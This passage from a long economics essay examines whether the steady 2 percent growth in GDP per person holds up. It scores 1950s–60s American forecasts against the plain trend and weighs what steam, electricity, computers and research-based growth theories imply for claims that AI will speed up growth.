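Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, later classified sixteen countries using more than 139 years of data. A single straight line, the strict form of the regularity, fitted only the United States and Canada. Three other members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had shifts in level but not in growth, while seven OECD members and four Asian countries had shifts in growth. Papell and Prodan conclude that recoveries from shocks do not drive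 these results.

Britain is the hardest case for the standard account. Its growth rose from 0.8 percent a year before 1909 to 2.1 percent after 1955 and stayed there until 2008, whereas growth from reconstruction should fade. Britain also wasn't closing the gap with the United States for most of that time. Its GDP per person was 72 percent of the American level in 1955 and 71 percent in 1990. Britain seems to have stopped falling behind and started growing at about the same rate as the United States, which had replaced it as the leading economy. That doesn't explain why Britain had grown so slowly when it was the leader.

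### Choosing the leader in hindsight

The British case raises the objection that economists chose the United States to represent the frontier with hindsight, because it became the richest large economy and stayed there. According to Bergeaud and colleagues, GDP per person in 1895 was higher in Australia, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Britain and Belgium than in the United States. An economist who chose the leader that year would have picked Australia, where GDP per person rose about 7-fold by 2013, or 1.6 percent a year.

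A country that stays in the lead for a century cannot have had a very long slump relative to its rivals, so choosing it in hindsight raises the average growth rate and excludes the worst slowdowns. But this does not explain the absence of a large acceleration, which forecasts of faster growth from AI would require, because a leader that suddenly sped up would have kept its lead and we would still have chosen it. The selection is a bigger problem if people cite the United States because its growth happens to have been steady, since that would exclude both slowdowns and accelerations.

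One way to avoid hindsight is to follow whichever large economy was ahead at each date. Using the levels derived above, the leader was Britain in 1874, with GDP per person of $3,390, and the United States in 1909, with $5,020. The leader's GDP per person grew 1.1 percent a year from 1874 to 1909 and 1.9 percent a year from then until 2008. Someone who extended the earlier rate would have forecast half of the leader's actual GDP per person in 2008.

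The size of this break depends on how far the United States was ahead of Britain, which is disputed. These levels put the US lead at 11 percent in 1909. The notes to the Maddison Project Database at Our World in Data instead give a lead of 26 percent for 1907–09 and show the two countries as equal in 1880. With the larger lead, Britain starts from a lower level in 1874, and growth at the frontier up to 1909 is about 1.5 percent a year.

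If the United States was behind Britain until about 1900, some of its early growth was catch-up, and its steady 2 percent trend combines that with later growth at the frontier. But Bergeaud and colleagues note that American manufacturing was already more productive than British manufacturing. Overall output per person was lower in the United States partly because a larger share of Americans worked on farms.

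Defenders of the 2 percent trend can reply that it also appears in the average of rich countries. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) reports that GDP per person in the OECD rose from $4,600 in 1900 to $41,500 in 2017. That is 1.9 percent a year, almost the same as in the United States, even though the average includes countries that suffered invasion, bombing and regime change.

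The average growth rate was less steady over periods of about thirty years. The table also shows how far actual GDP per person ended up from a forecast that extended the previous period's growth rate.

| Period | OECD growth | OECD outcome compared with forecast | US growth | US outcome compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1930 | 1.2% | | 1.4% | |
| 1931–1960 | 2.0% | 27% higher | 2.2% | 27% higher |
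| 1961–1990 | 2.9% | 30% higher | 2.5% | 9% higher |
| 1991–2017 | 1.4% | 33% lower | 1.5% | 23% lower |

Growth rose and fell in both the OECD and the United States, but the gap between the best and worst periods was 1.7 percentage points in the OECD and 1.1 in the United States. Reconstruction and catch-up probably explain much of that difference, but they don't easily explain why American growth followed the same pattern.

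The OECD average does not fully answer the selection objection either. It includes the United States, so it is not independent evidence. Müller and colleagues also use the 2017 membership, which favours countries that had become or remained rich by then. Argentina, for example, was among the richer countries in 1900 but is not in the average. Their broader sample is less open to this criticism, and its median country grew by 2.1 percent a year. For most countries in it, however, the data begin only in 1950 or later.

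Rich countries grew slowly in the early twenty-first century, though at different rates. R Street Institute's *Growth in per-capita GDP* compares the ten largest advanced economies over the century's first fifteen years. Their GDP per person grew by an average of 0.73 percent a year. Australia grew fastest, at 1.44 percent a year, while Italy's GDP per person fell by 7 percent over the period. The United States and Japan ranked fifth and sixth, with almost the same growth rate. American GDP per person rose by 14 percent over the fifteen years, whereas a 2 percent trend would have raised it by 35 percent.

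## American forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s scored

The 1929 forecast is hypothetical, and anyone who constructs such a test already knows how it turned out. In the 1950s and 1960s, however, several American groups published forecasts of the whole economy 25 to 40 years ahead, with enough numbers to score them today. Three are still fairly well known:

- In 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman appointed a commission under William Paley to study whether the country would run short of raw materials. Its report, *Resources for Freedom* (1952), has forecasts for 1975.
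- Paley then founded a research institute, which published forecasts for 2000 by Hans Landsberg, Leonard Fischman and Joseph Fisher in Resources for the Future's *Resources in America's Future* (1963).
- The military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener also made forecasts for 2000. Kahn and Wiener (1967), in *Toward the Year 2000*, give a short version of their book *The Year 2000*.

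Economists were still debating whether rich economies would stagnate, a fear that dated from the 1930s. In *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II*, Fogel (2005) calls that fear far too pessimistic in hindsight.

### How the forecasters built their totals

The Paley Commission multiplied the size of the workforce by hours of work and output per hour. Landsberg, in *Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*, gives its assumptions for 1950–75. The labour force would grow from 63 to 82 million, the work week would shrink by 15 percent, and output per hour would rise by 2.5 percent a year. Together these give

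1.30 × 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.05

so GNP would roughly double. The commission remarked that this was about as fast as GNP had grown over the previous century, so its detailed method led to much the same place as a trend line.

Resources for the Future made low, medium and high projections and considered the medium ones most likely, as it explains in *Scientific Design for a Crystal Ball*. Daly reviewed the study in *Long-Run Economic Projections* and found that its GNP figures apparently came from employment and an assumed trend in GNP per worker, without a separate step for hours. He thought the steadiness of past growth was "largely a crutch" that explained little about causes. He quoted Mark Twain, who extrapolated the shortening of the Lower Mississippi backward to conclude that it had once been 1.3 million miles long.

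Kahn and Wiener called their forecast "surprise-free". They extended current tendencies, adjusted them for what experts then expected, and left out wars, depressions and other shocks. They forecast that GNP per person would rise from about $3,560 in 1965 to between under $5,000 and more than $15,000 in 2000, which implies growth of about 1.0 to 4.2 percent a year. They expected a population of 320 million, and their best estimate of total GNP was close to the top of a range that ended at nearly $4,000 billion. If "close to the top" means $3,000 to $4,000 billion, their best estimate implies growth per person of 2.8 to 3.7 percent a year.

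Forecasts in old dollars are easy to misjudge. In *Predicting the Year 2000 in 1964*, Blackman (2012) reviews a magazine issue that forecast 331 million Americans and a GNP of $2 trillion in 2000. He concludes that it was close on population but "bombed" on GNP, which was actually $10 trillion. The population figure matches the one from Resources for the Future, so the GNP figure was probably in 1960 dollars too. Actual GNP in 2000 was about $1.98 trillion in those dollars, which would make the GNP forecast almost exactly right. The population forecast was 18 percent too high.

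### Errors in population, hours and productivity

Landsberg also gives the outcomes for the Paley Commission's forecasts. The last row follows from his figures for GNP and population.

| | 1950 | Forecast for 1975 | Actual | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 151 million | 193 million | 216 million | 12% higher |
| Labour force | 63 million | 82 million | 95 million | 16% higher |
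| Work week (1950 = 100) | 100 | 85 | 90 | 6% higher |
| GNP (1950 = 100) | 100 | 200 | 225 | 13% higher |
| GNP per person (1950 = 100) | 100 | 156 | 157 | less than 1% higher |

The commission did not foresee how long the baby boom would last or how many women would take jobs. It underestimated population and output by almost the same percentage, so its implied forecast that GNP per person would grow 1.8 percent a year was almost exactly right.

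The productivity error is harder to measure. Landsberg puts growth in output per hour at 3 percent a year, faster than the commission assumed. With his figures for the labour force and the work week, that rate would have raised GNP 2.8-fold, but GNP rose only 2.25-fold. Dividing GNP by total hours gives productivity growth of about 2 percent a year. The 3 percent may cover only private business. The labour force also includes the unemployed, who were numerous in the recession year of 1975. If 2 percent is closer to the truth for the whole economy, the commission overestimated output per hour and underestimated hours per person, and those errors also cancelled.

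The errors in the 1963 study also offset one another. The table uses the medium forecast and 1960 dollars. Actual GNP is the 1960 figure scaled up by real GDP growth since then.

| | 1960 | Forecast for 2000 | Actual | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 180 million | 331 million | 281 million | 15% lower |
| Employment | 69 million | 137 million | 138 million | 1% higher |
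| GNP per worker | $7,300 | $16,100 | $14,300 | 11% lower |
| GNP | $504 billion | $2,200 billion | $1,980 billion | 10% lower |
| GNP per person | $2,800 | $6,650 | $7,040 | 6% higher |

The employment forecast was nearly exact even though there were 50 million fewer Americans than expected. Birth rates fell after the baby boom, and women's employment again rose faster than forecasters had assumed, so 49 percent of the population had jobs in 2000 instead of the 41 percent the forecast implied. The larger share of people working more than made up for the slower growth in output per worker, which was 1.7 percent a year instead of 2.0.

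The forecast of total GNP was even more accurate for the first twenty years. Resources for the Future's *Looking into the Future* gives a medium figure of $1,060 billion for 1980, with a range of $960 billion to $1,250 billion. Actual GNP was about $1,040 billion.

The 1963 study had no separate forecast for hours, but Daly describes one by the Department of Agriculture. That forecast assumed that hours per worker would fall by 0.4 to 0.5 percent a year and that output per hour would rise by about 2.4 percent. Hours fell by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2011. If they fell at that rate from 1960 to 2000, output per hour grew by roughly 1.9 percent a year over that period, so once again people worked more and produced less per hour than forecasters expected.

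In Resources for the Future's *Projections in Retrospect* (1975), Landsberg listed reasons why such forecasts fail and warned against relying on relationships that have been constant in the past but "may hide internal divergences". GNP per person is a good example, because its growth stayed close to these two forecasts while the share of people with jobs and output per worker did not.

### Compared with the plain trend

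The table compares these forecasts with the plain trend, meaning average growth since 1870 extended from the same base year, again on revised data.

| Forecast | Period | Growth per person, forecast | Plain trend | Actual | Outcome compared with forecast | Outcome compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paley Commission | 1950–75 | 1.8% | 1.95% | 1.8% | less than 1% higher | 3% lower |
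| Resources for the Future | 1960–2000 | 2.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 6% higher | 17% higher |
| Kahn and Wiener, best estimate | 1965–2000 | 2.8–3.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 20–40% lower | 6% higher |

The Paley Commission's forecast was slightly more accurate than the trend only because of the 1975 recession. Measured against 1972 or 1973, the trend was slightly more accurate. Cooper (1975), in *Resource Needs Revisited*, prefers 1972 because the commission used "1975" to mean some time in the 1970s. On his figures, GNP per person grew 2.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1972, ending 10 percent above the commission's path and 6 percent above the trend. Jones's revised data give growth of 2.5 percent a year up to 1973, which widens the gaps to 17 and 13 percent.

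Resources for the Future beat the trend by 11 percentage points, the clearest win for detailed forecasting. A trend based on the institute's own data would have done even worse. In those data, GNP rose thirtyfold over the previous century while population rose from 31 to 180 million, so GNP per person grew by 1.7 percent a year. Actual GDP per person in 2000 was 30 percent higher than an extension of that rate would have predicted. But 2000 was a boom year. If both forecasts are extended at the same rates to 2025, GDP per person is about 11 percent below the institute's forecast and 5 percent above the trend.

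Kahn and Wiener did much worse than the trend, probably because they gave too much weight to the recent boom. Real GDP grew by 28 percent between 1960 and 1965, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Real GDP and real GDP per capita, by region and country/economy* (2006). That is about 3.4 percent a year per person. They also thought governments had learned to keep economies stable and growing, but productivity growth slowed a few years later. The outcome, about $7,500 per person in 1965 dollars, was still within their range, but the range allowed for growth from half the trend rate to double it.

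### Less famous forecasts

These three forecasts may not be typical, since people tend to remember forecasts that were unusually good, bold or influential. Daly's review includes four other medium forecasts for 2000 from the same few years, so we can check whether the 1963 study was typical. GNP is in 1960 dollars.

| Forecaster | Population | GNP | Implied growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future | 331 million | $2,200 billion | 2.2% |
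| Department of Agriculture | 358 million | $2,175 billion | 2.0% |
| National Planning Association | 350 million | $2,039 billion | 1.9% |
| Forest Service | 356 million | $2,061 billion | 1.8% |
| Department of Commerce | 380 million | $2,070 billion | 1.7% |
| Actual | 281 million | $1,980 billion | 2.3% |

The Resources for the Future forecast, the one that is remembered, was the best of the five for GNP per person and the worst for total GNP. Actual GNP per person was 15 to 29 percent higher than the other four predicted. Three of those four did worse than the plain trend, and the Department of Agriculture did only slightly better. Judging by Resources for the Future alone would therefore make experts seem better at beating the trend than they were.

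Some shorter-term forecasts were too low and others too high. Time's *The $750 Billion Challenge* reported that the Labor Department expected living standards to rise by close to 25 percent in the 1960s, but GDP per person rose by about a third. In another Time report, the economist James Knowles projected that total output would grow 4.7 percent a year until 1975 if unemployment averaged 4 percent, and 5.2 percent if it averaged 3 percent. Output actually grew about 3.7 percent a year from 1960 to 1975.

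Even with these additions, the evidence is closer to one or two tests of expert forecasting than to eight or ten, because the forecasts were not independent. Daly notes that virtually all the population forecasts began with the same Census Bureau projections, and that the studies used similar methods. The forecast periods also overlap, so one unexpected development, such as the rise in women's employment, affected nearly all of the studies.

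### Materials and technologies

The same forecasters were much less accurate about the parts of the economy than about the total. Cooper compared the Paley Commission's projections for 24 minerals with consumption in 1972 and found a mean error of 46 percent. On the same measure, its GNP projection was about 10 percent too low. The commission expected magnesium consumption to rise almost twentyfold, but it rose less than sixfold. Tin consumption fell by a quarter instead of rising by the projected 18 percent. The commission found it "difficult to see" how Americans would pay for more than 75 million telephones in 1975, but they already had 116 million in 1972.

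The commission overestimated consumption of 17 of the 24 minerals even though it underestimated GNP, so a better GNP forecast would have made most of these projections worse. Cooper attributes the overestimates mainly to the commission's ignoring technical change beyond what was known in 1950, when in fact industry learned to use less material for each unit of output. The forecast for total energy use was more accurate. The commission expected a 97 percent rise, and the actual rise by 1972 was 112 percent.

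The evidence about materials is less exact for the 1963 study. The study projected that needs for energy and metals would triple by 2000 without any general shortage. Newell, introducing the work 60 years later, judged it largely correct about material resources, but that judgment concerns whether supplies would be adequate, not how accurate the forecast was for each material.

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought were almost certain to arrive by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of experts judge them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that the panel rated about 45 percent as accurate. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were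 hugely overconfident, but cautions that many items were vague and that no contemporary expert survey exists for comparison.

The forecasters did far better in computing and communications, where about 80 percent of their forecasts were right. They correctly expected businesses to use computers everywhere, satellites to broadcast directly to homes, and long-distance communication to become cheap. They still overestimated economic growth by a wide margin.

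## Steam, electricity and computers: why no break shows in the total

Kahn and Wiener could be right about computers but wrong about growth because even the most important technologies have had little effect on the long-run growth rate. Economists call technologies such as steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularised in a 1995 paper. They spread across most of the economy, keep improving for decades, and lead their users to invent more.

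*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Better lighting had only a level effect. It raised productivity while workplaces were installing it, but growth returned to its old rate once they all had it. The dynamo also led to new factory layouts, steelmaking methods and chemical processes, each with its own level effect, so the boost to growth lasted longer.

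Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. An extra 1.25 points for 15 years makes a country about 20 percent richer, but growth then returns to normal. The puzzle is why none of these technologies produced a lasting trend break in the United States after 1870.

### How much one technology can add

Growth accounting gives a rule for the size of the effect. A technology's contribution is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its rate of improvement or expansion, plus any gains to users beyond what they pay for. In more detail, it is the sum of

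- the share of national income earned by the new equipment × growth in that equipment per worker
- the share of output from the industry that supplies it × TFP growth in that industry
- spillovers, such as the gains from reorganising a factory around the new equipment.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) applied the first two parts to Britain. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2 percent a year and income from steam engines made up 1.2 percent of national income, so extra engines added 0.012 × 5.2 ≈ 0.06 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. Cheaper steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways added 0.26.

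| Period | Growth in steam horsepower per worker | Engines' share of income | Points from engines | Points from railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Horsepower per worker grew at a similar rate throughout, but until the middle of the nineteenth century steam engines were too small a part of the economy for this to affect total growth much. From 1830 to 1870 steam accounted for about a quarter of growth in output per worker, which was only a little over 1 percent a year.

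In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) estimated that electricity contributed 0.56 percentage points a year to US growth in 1899–1929 and 0.98 points in 1919–29. This implies about 0.35 points a year for the first twenty years. Spillovers made up 0.7 of the 0.98 points. The 0.56 figure is probably too high, because he had to use the industry's size in 1925 for all thirty years.

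His later paper includes estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for information technology (IT), which covers computers, software and communications equipment. The table compares each technology with total growth, measured as GDP per person for electricity and output per hour in private non-farm business for IT.

| Technology | Period | Contribution, in points | Total growth | Growth from everything else |
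|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1899–1919 | 0.35 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Electricity | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| IT | 1974–90 | 0.68 | 1.36% | 0.68% |
| IT | 1991–95 | 0.87 | 1.54% | 0.67% |
| IT | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 2.43% | 0.64% |

More recent estimates are harder to compare. According to an abstract for a 2026 talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, software and software research accounted for half of the 2 percent annual growth in American output per hour from 2017 to 2024, or about one percentage point a year.

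IT's contribution looks larger than those of the older technologies partly because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to IT's contribution. Without the adjustment, IT before 1995 would still be far ahead of steam but about level with electricity in 1899–1929. The IT figures also leave out spillovers, which would raise them.

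Of the cases here, only IT in the late 1990s contributed more than 1 percentage point of growth, and that lasted only a few years (a later section covers the revival and its end). If a technology contributes half a point at its peak, even doubling that contribution would be hard to see in the total.

### Why the gains arrive slowly

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. Even then, steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. Early engines used a lot of coal, and water was cheaper for many purposes. High-pressure engines became economical in textile mills only in the 1840s, after boilers improved. In 1870 almost half of all steam power was still in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services hardly used it. Crafts estimates that steam's main effect on growth came about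 80 years after Watt's engine, while electricity's came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

Early adopters also tend to gain little at first. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a firm should switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch initially saves almost nothing. The gains come later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If firms switch gradually and at about the right time, productivity does not jump, and no break shows in the total.

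In a 1990 comparison of the dynamo and the computer, the economic historian Paul David described another reason electricity took a long time. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The larger gains required giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the machines to suit the flow of work instead of the shafts. That often meant a new building, and few owners would scrap a working factory to get one.

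TFP growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent a year in 1919–29, when this redesign became widespread. But manufacturing was only about 30 percent of the economy.

Reorganisation also distorts the productivity figures. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees sells $100 million of goods a year. It moves 50 people from production to redesigning its work around a new technology, and sales fall to $95 million. The accounts would count a new office built by those 50 people as output, but they don't count the redesign. Measured output per worker therefore falls by 5 percent, even though the company has produced something of lasting value. The next year the 50 people return to production, and the redesign raises sales to $110 million. Measured productivity rises by 16 percent, although the true improvement is 10 percent.

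Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity first dips and then rises steeply. Syverson reports that productivity can be understated for well over a decade and that the accumulated error can exceed 10 percent. But the J-curve mainly affects when gains appear in the data. It can explain why an acceleration comes late, but it also makes the eventual acceleration look larger, so it can't explain why no acceleration lasts.

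### Why the gains fade or blend together

When a technology gets cheaper, its share of spending falls unless people buy enough more to offset the lower price. This has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, despite an enormous increase in computing power. By the accounting rule, a stock of computers that grows 20 percent a year adds 0.86 percentage points to growth when the share is 4.3 percent, but 0.60 points when it is 3.0 percent. A technology's contribution to growth can therefore shrink even while the technology improves at the same rate.

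This did not happen with steam, at least before 1910. The annual cost of a horsepower fell by about 80 percent between 1830 and 1910, but the number of horsepower rose roughly 60-fold and the engines' share of income kept growing. Falling prices therefore help explain why computers did not keep raising the growth rate after 2000, but they are not a general explanation.

Overlap between technologies is a more general explanation. Suppose a new technology arrives every 20 years, and each raises GDP per person by 40 percent, spread evenly over 60 years. Each adds about 0.56 points a year, and three are always spreading at once, so growth is a steady 1.7 percent. No arrival causes a break, because each new technology starts adding to growth just as an older one stops. If the arrivals stopped, growth would fall immediately to two thirds of its original rate, to one third 20 years later, and to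 zero 20 years after that. Each technology raises the level of GDP per person without permanently raising its growth rate, so all of the long-run growth comes from new technologies continuing to arrive.

The smooth total depends in large part on new technologies arriving at regular intervals. Nintil, a research blog, argues that many technologies arriving at random would also produce fairly smooth growth, whereas clusters of inventions would produce fast and slow periods. The American record is somewhere in between. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg model an economy in which one general-purpose technology follows another. It goes through long cycles in which productivity first grows slowly or falls, and takes off only after firms have invested in enough complementary equipment. Such cycles would be obvious in the data if one technology dominated growth at a time,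 but on Crafts's estimates neither steam nor electricity ever did.

### Does "no break" mean "no effect"?

Total growth is too noisy to show effects of the size that Crafts finds for these technologies, so the straight line is weak evidence that they did not matter for growth. Annual growth before 1930 varied so much that a ten-year average has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than electricity's entire contribution in the 1920s.

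The other problem is that we don't know how fast the economy would have grown without these technologies. Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, the 2 percent trend already includes the effects of a series of technological revolutions, and the economy would have fallen below it without them. This fits his observation that the United States has had to put ever more resources into research just to maintain its growth rate, which the next section discusses.

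The accounting estimates give this reading some support. Electricity's contribution rose by about 0.6 percentage points after 1919, but GDP per person grew only slightly faster, so growth from everything else must have slowed by about half a point. Output per hour in private business grew 3.3 percent a year during the post-war boom of 1948 to 1973, when computers were still a tiny part of the economy. In the slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s it grew 1.36 percent a year, and sources other than IT provided only about 0.7 points of that. Without IT, growth would apparently have been about half as fast.

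But Crafts stresses that the contributions he estimates are gross, meaning they count everything the new equipment produced and ignore what firms would have bought instead. So they don't quite measure how much lower growth would have been without IT. In the IT estimates, the contribution of other kinds of capital fell from 0.36 points in 1974–90 to 0.06 in 1991–95 and 0.17 in 1996–2001. Some of that fall may have happened because firms bought computers instead of other machines, in which case the net effect of IT was smaller.

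Historians who have estimated the net effects of single inventions have found them to be small. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower, since older engines and water wheels could have supplied most of the power. Robert Fogel concluded that no single innovation was vital to nineteenth-century growth. One technology may be replaceable with little economic loss, but it doesn't follow that all of them together were, because the substitutes for one new technology often include other new technologies.

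Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if automation in general had stopped. They treat the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and write TFP growth as

TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP growth is roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2 percent a year, where −0.1 is the baseline, 0.35 is capital's share of income and 3.6 is the annual percentage improvement in machines. The baseline covers improvements in people's own productivity at their tasks and anything else that raises output generally. In the counterfactual, machines keep improving at the same rate, but firms can use them only for the tasks that were already automated in 1950. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and the contribution from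 better machines falls with it, which eliminates at least 87 percent of TFP growth.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure (the paper is marked preliminary). Jones and Tonetti measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. Jones and Tonetti also assume that researchers would not have responded by improving something else. The calculation still shows that growth can be steady even if automation is responsible for nearly all of it.

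### Evidence that could separate the two readings

If growth depends on general-purpose technologies, it should slow when one declines before the next is ready. The classic example is late Victorian Britain, when steam was mature and electricity was still new. Crafts finds little evidence that this happened. Steam's contribution to growth fell by less than 0.2 percentage points after 1870, factories were still adding steam engines quickly, and statistical tests show at most a slight weakening of Britain's growth trend. Steam's contribution was probably too small for its decline to show in the total, so the lack of a clear slowdown is only weak evidence against the idea that growth depends on such technologies.

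Comparisons between industries are more informative. Paul David and Gavin Wright found that in the 1920s TFP accelerated more in industries that had adopted individual electric motors more widely. They estimate that these motors accounted for 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's TFP growth, or half of its acceleration. A similar test for steam compares places. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, note that water power restricted factories to places with suitable terrain and climate, so if steam mattered, places without good rivers should have gained the most from better engines.

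Syverson has tried the industry comparison for AI. American sectors with higher AI adoption in 2025 had larger increases in their contribution to productivity growth after 2019, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. It was weak in large part because retail productivity accelerated sharply despite low adoption.

These tests can show that adopters did better than non-adopters, but none can show whether the whole economy did better, because adopters may have drawn capital and skilled workers away from everyone else. The ideal comparison would be with a rich country that went without electricity or computers for several decades, but no such country exists.

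### Is AI a different kind of technology?

The usual objection to applying this history to AI is that earlier technologies took over particular tasks and left people with the rest. A steam engine replaced muscle and water wheels, but it could not manage the mill or design a better engine. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies have usually changed economies gradually, but argues that AI could be revolutionary if it eventually replaces human labour. Automating research would matter most, because new ideas are the main source of long-run growth in most economic models of growth, and AI that produced ideas could also improve itself.

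Some technologies before AI also aided research. Baily and colleagues class the microscope as an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive, and put generative AI in the same category. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, sees a new method of invention as the essence of the first Industrial Revolution. In an essay quoted by Conversable Economist, Jones points out that many of the great technologies since 1870 automated some of the work of research, apparently without changing the long-run growth rate.

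People also made similar claims about computers. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was wrong about the date, but hardware improved more than almost anyone expected. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone who knew in 1970 that this would happen could easily have forecast mass unemployment or explosive growth, but GDP per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year or less.

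This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster growth because AI is improving quickly, since computers improved extremely fast for fifty years. It is a much weaker reply to the claim about replacing labour. The machines Simon predicted were never built, so the computer era shows only what happens when machines take over some tasks very cheaply and people keep the others. Neither that era nor any earlier one had machines that could do nearly all tasks, including research.

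## Growth theories that predicted a change in the rate

Since the 1980s, many economists have worked with theories of endogenous growth, in which the growth rate depends on choices such as how much a country invests or how many researchers it employs. In Robert Solow's older theory, such choices affected the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, which depended on technical progress that the theory left unexplained. Investment, schooling and research all rose in rich countries after the Second World War, so under the newer theories growth should have risen too. Jones used his 1929 exercise to point out that it hadn't.

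### Investment

In the simplest of these theories, output is proportional to capital. Leaving population growth aside, this gives

growth rate = output per unit of capital × share of output invested − share of capital that wears out each year

Capital in this theory includes skills and knowledge as well as machines. Adding machines alone would bring diminishing returns, but the theory assumes that skills grow along with them and that returns to the two together do not diminish. More investment therefore raises growth permanently. If the capital stock is worth three years of output, investing an extra 1 percent of output each year adds a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which makes the country 18 percent richer after 50 years than it would have been.

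Investment did rise, especially in equipment. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on equipment went from 4.4 to 7.2 percent of GDP in the United States, from 4.3 to 8.0 percent in France and from 3.4 to 9.8 percent in Japan. Growth fell in France and Japan and did not rise in the United States.

The end of catch-up growth could have hidden the benefits in France and Japan. But Jones also estimated how growth responds to investment across fifteen countries, with a separate growth trend for each. When investment rose permanently by one point, most of the extra growth came in the same year, and the effect on growth lasted eight to ten years at most. Output ended up about 1.1 percent higher, which is close to the small level effect in Solow's theory and far below 18 percent.

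### Research

By then many theorists had moved on to models in which growth comes from research. Paul Romer published one in 1990, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman another in 1991, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt a third in 1992. In these models ideas differ from machines because any number of people can use the same idea at once. One more tractor helps one farm, while a better tractor design can help every farm. If A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers, the central equation is

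growth rate of A = β × R

where β is a constant. Twice as many researchers means twice as much growth.

The number of American scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If growth had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 2 percent a year to about 10 percent. But TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Jones's tests for a change in growth were too imprecise to rule out a doubling, but a fivefold increase would have been obvious.

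The prediction still fails if we include the foreign research that American growth also depends on, because the number of researchers grew rapidly in the other large economies too. In the models' defence, nobody had offered them as forecasts. Their inventors wanted to explain why firms innovate, and assumed a constant population for simplicity. The failed prediction follows from the central equation only when the number of researchers grows.

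### Why steady growth might need ever more researchers

Jones kept most of the research-based theory but changed the central equation to

new ideas per year = β × R × A^φ

The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers. If it is negative, the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

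growth rate of A = β × R / A^(1−φ)

With φ = 1 the denominator disappears, which leaves the original equation. With φ below 1, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth can stay constant only if R and A^(1−φ) grow at the same rate. If R grows at rate n and A grows at rate g, this requires n = (1−φ) × g, so

g = n / (1 − φ)

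The stock of ideas grows as fast as the number of researchers if φ is 0, and a third as fast if φ is −2.

In semi-endogenous growth theory, firms still innovate for profit, but a research subsidy raises the level of GDP per person without raising its long-run growth rate. The subsidy increases the number of researchers once, while the number needed to sustain a given growth rate keeps rising. The theory explains how research effort could multiply while the growth rate stayed steady. In the long run, however, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so growth in GDP per person depends on population growth.

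### A forecast of much slower growth

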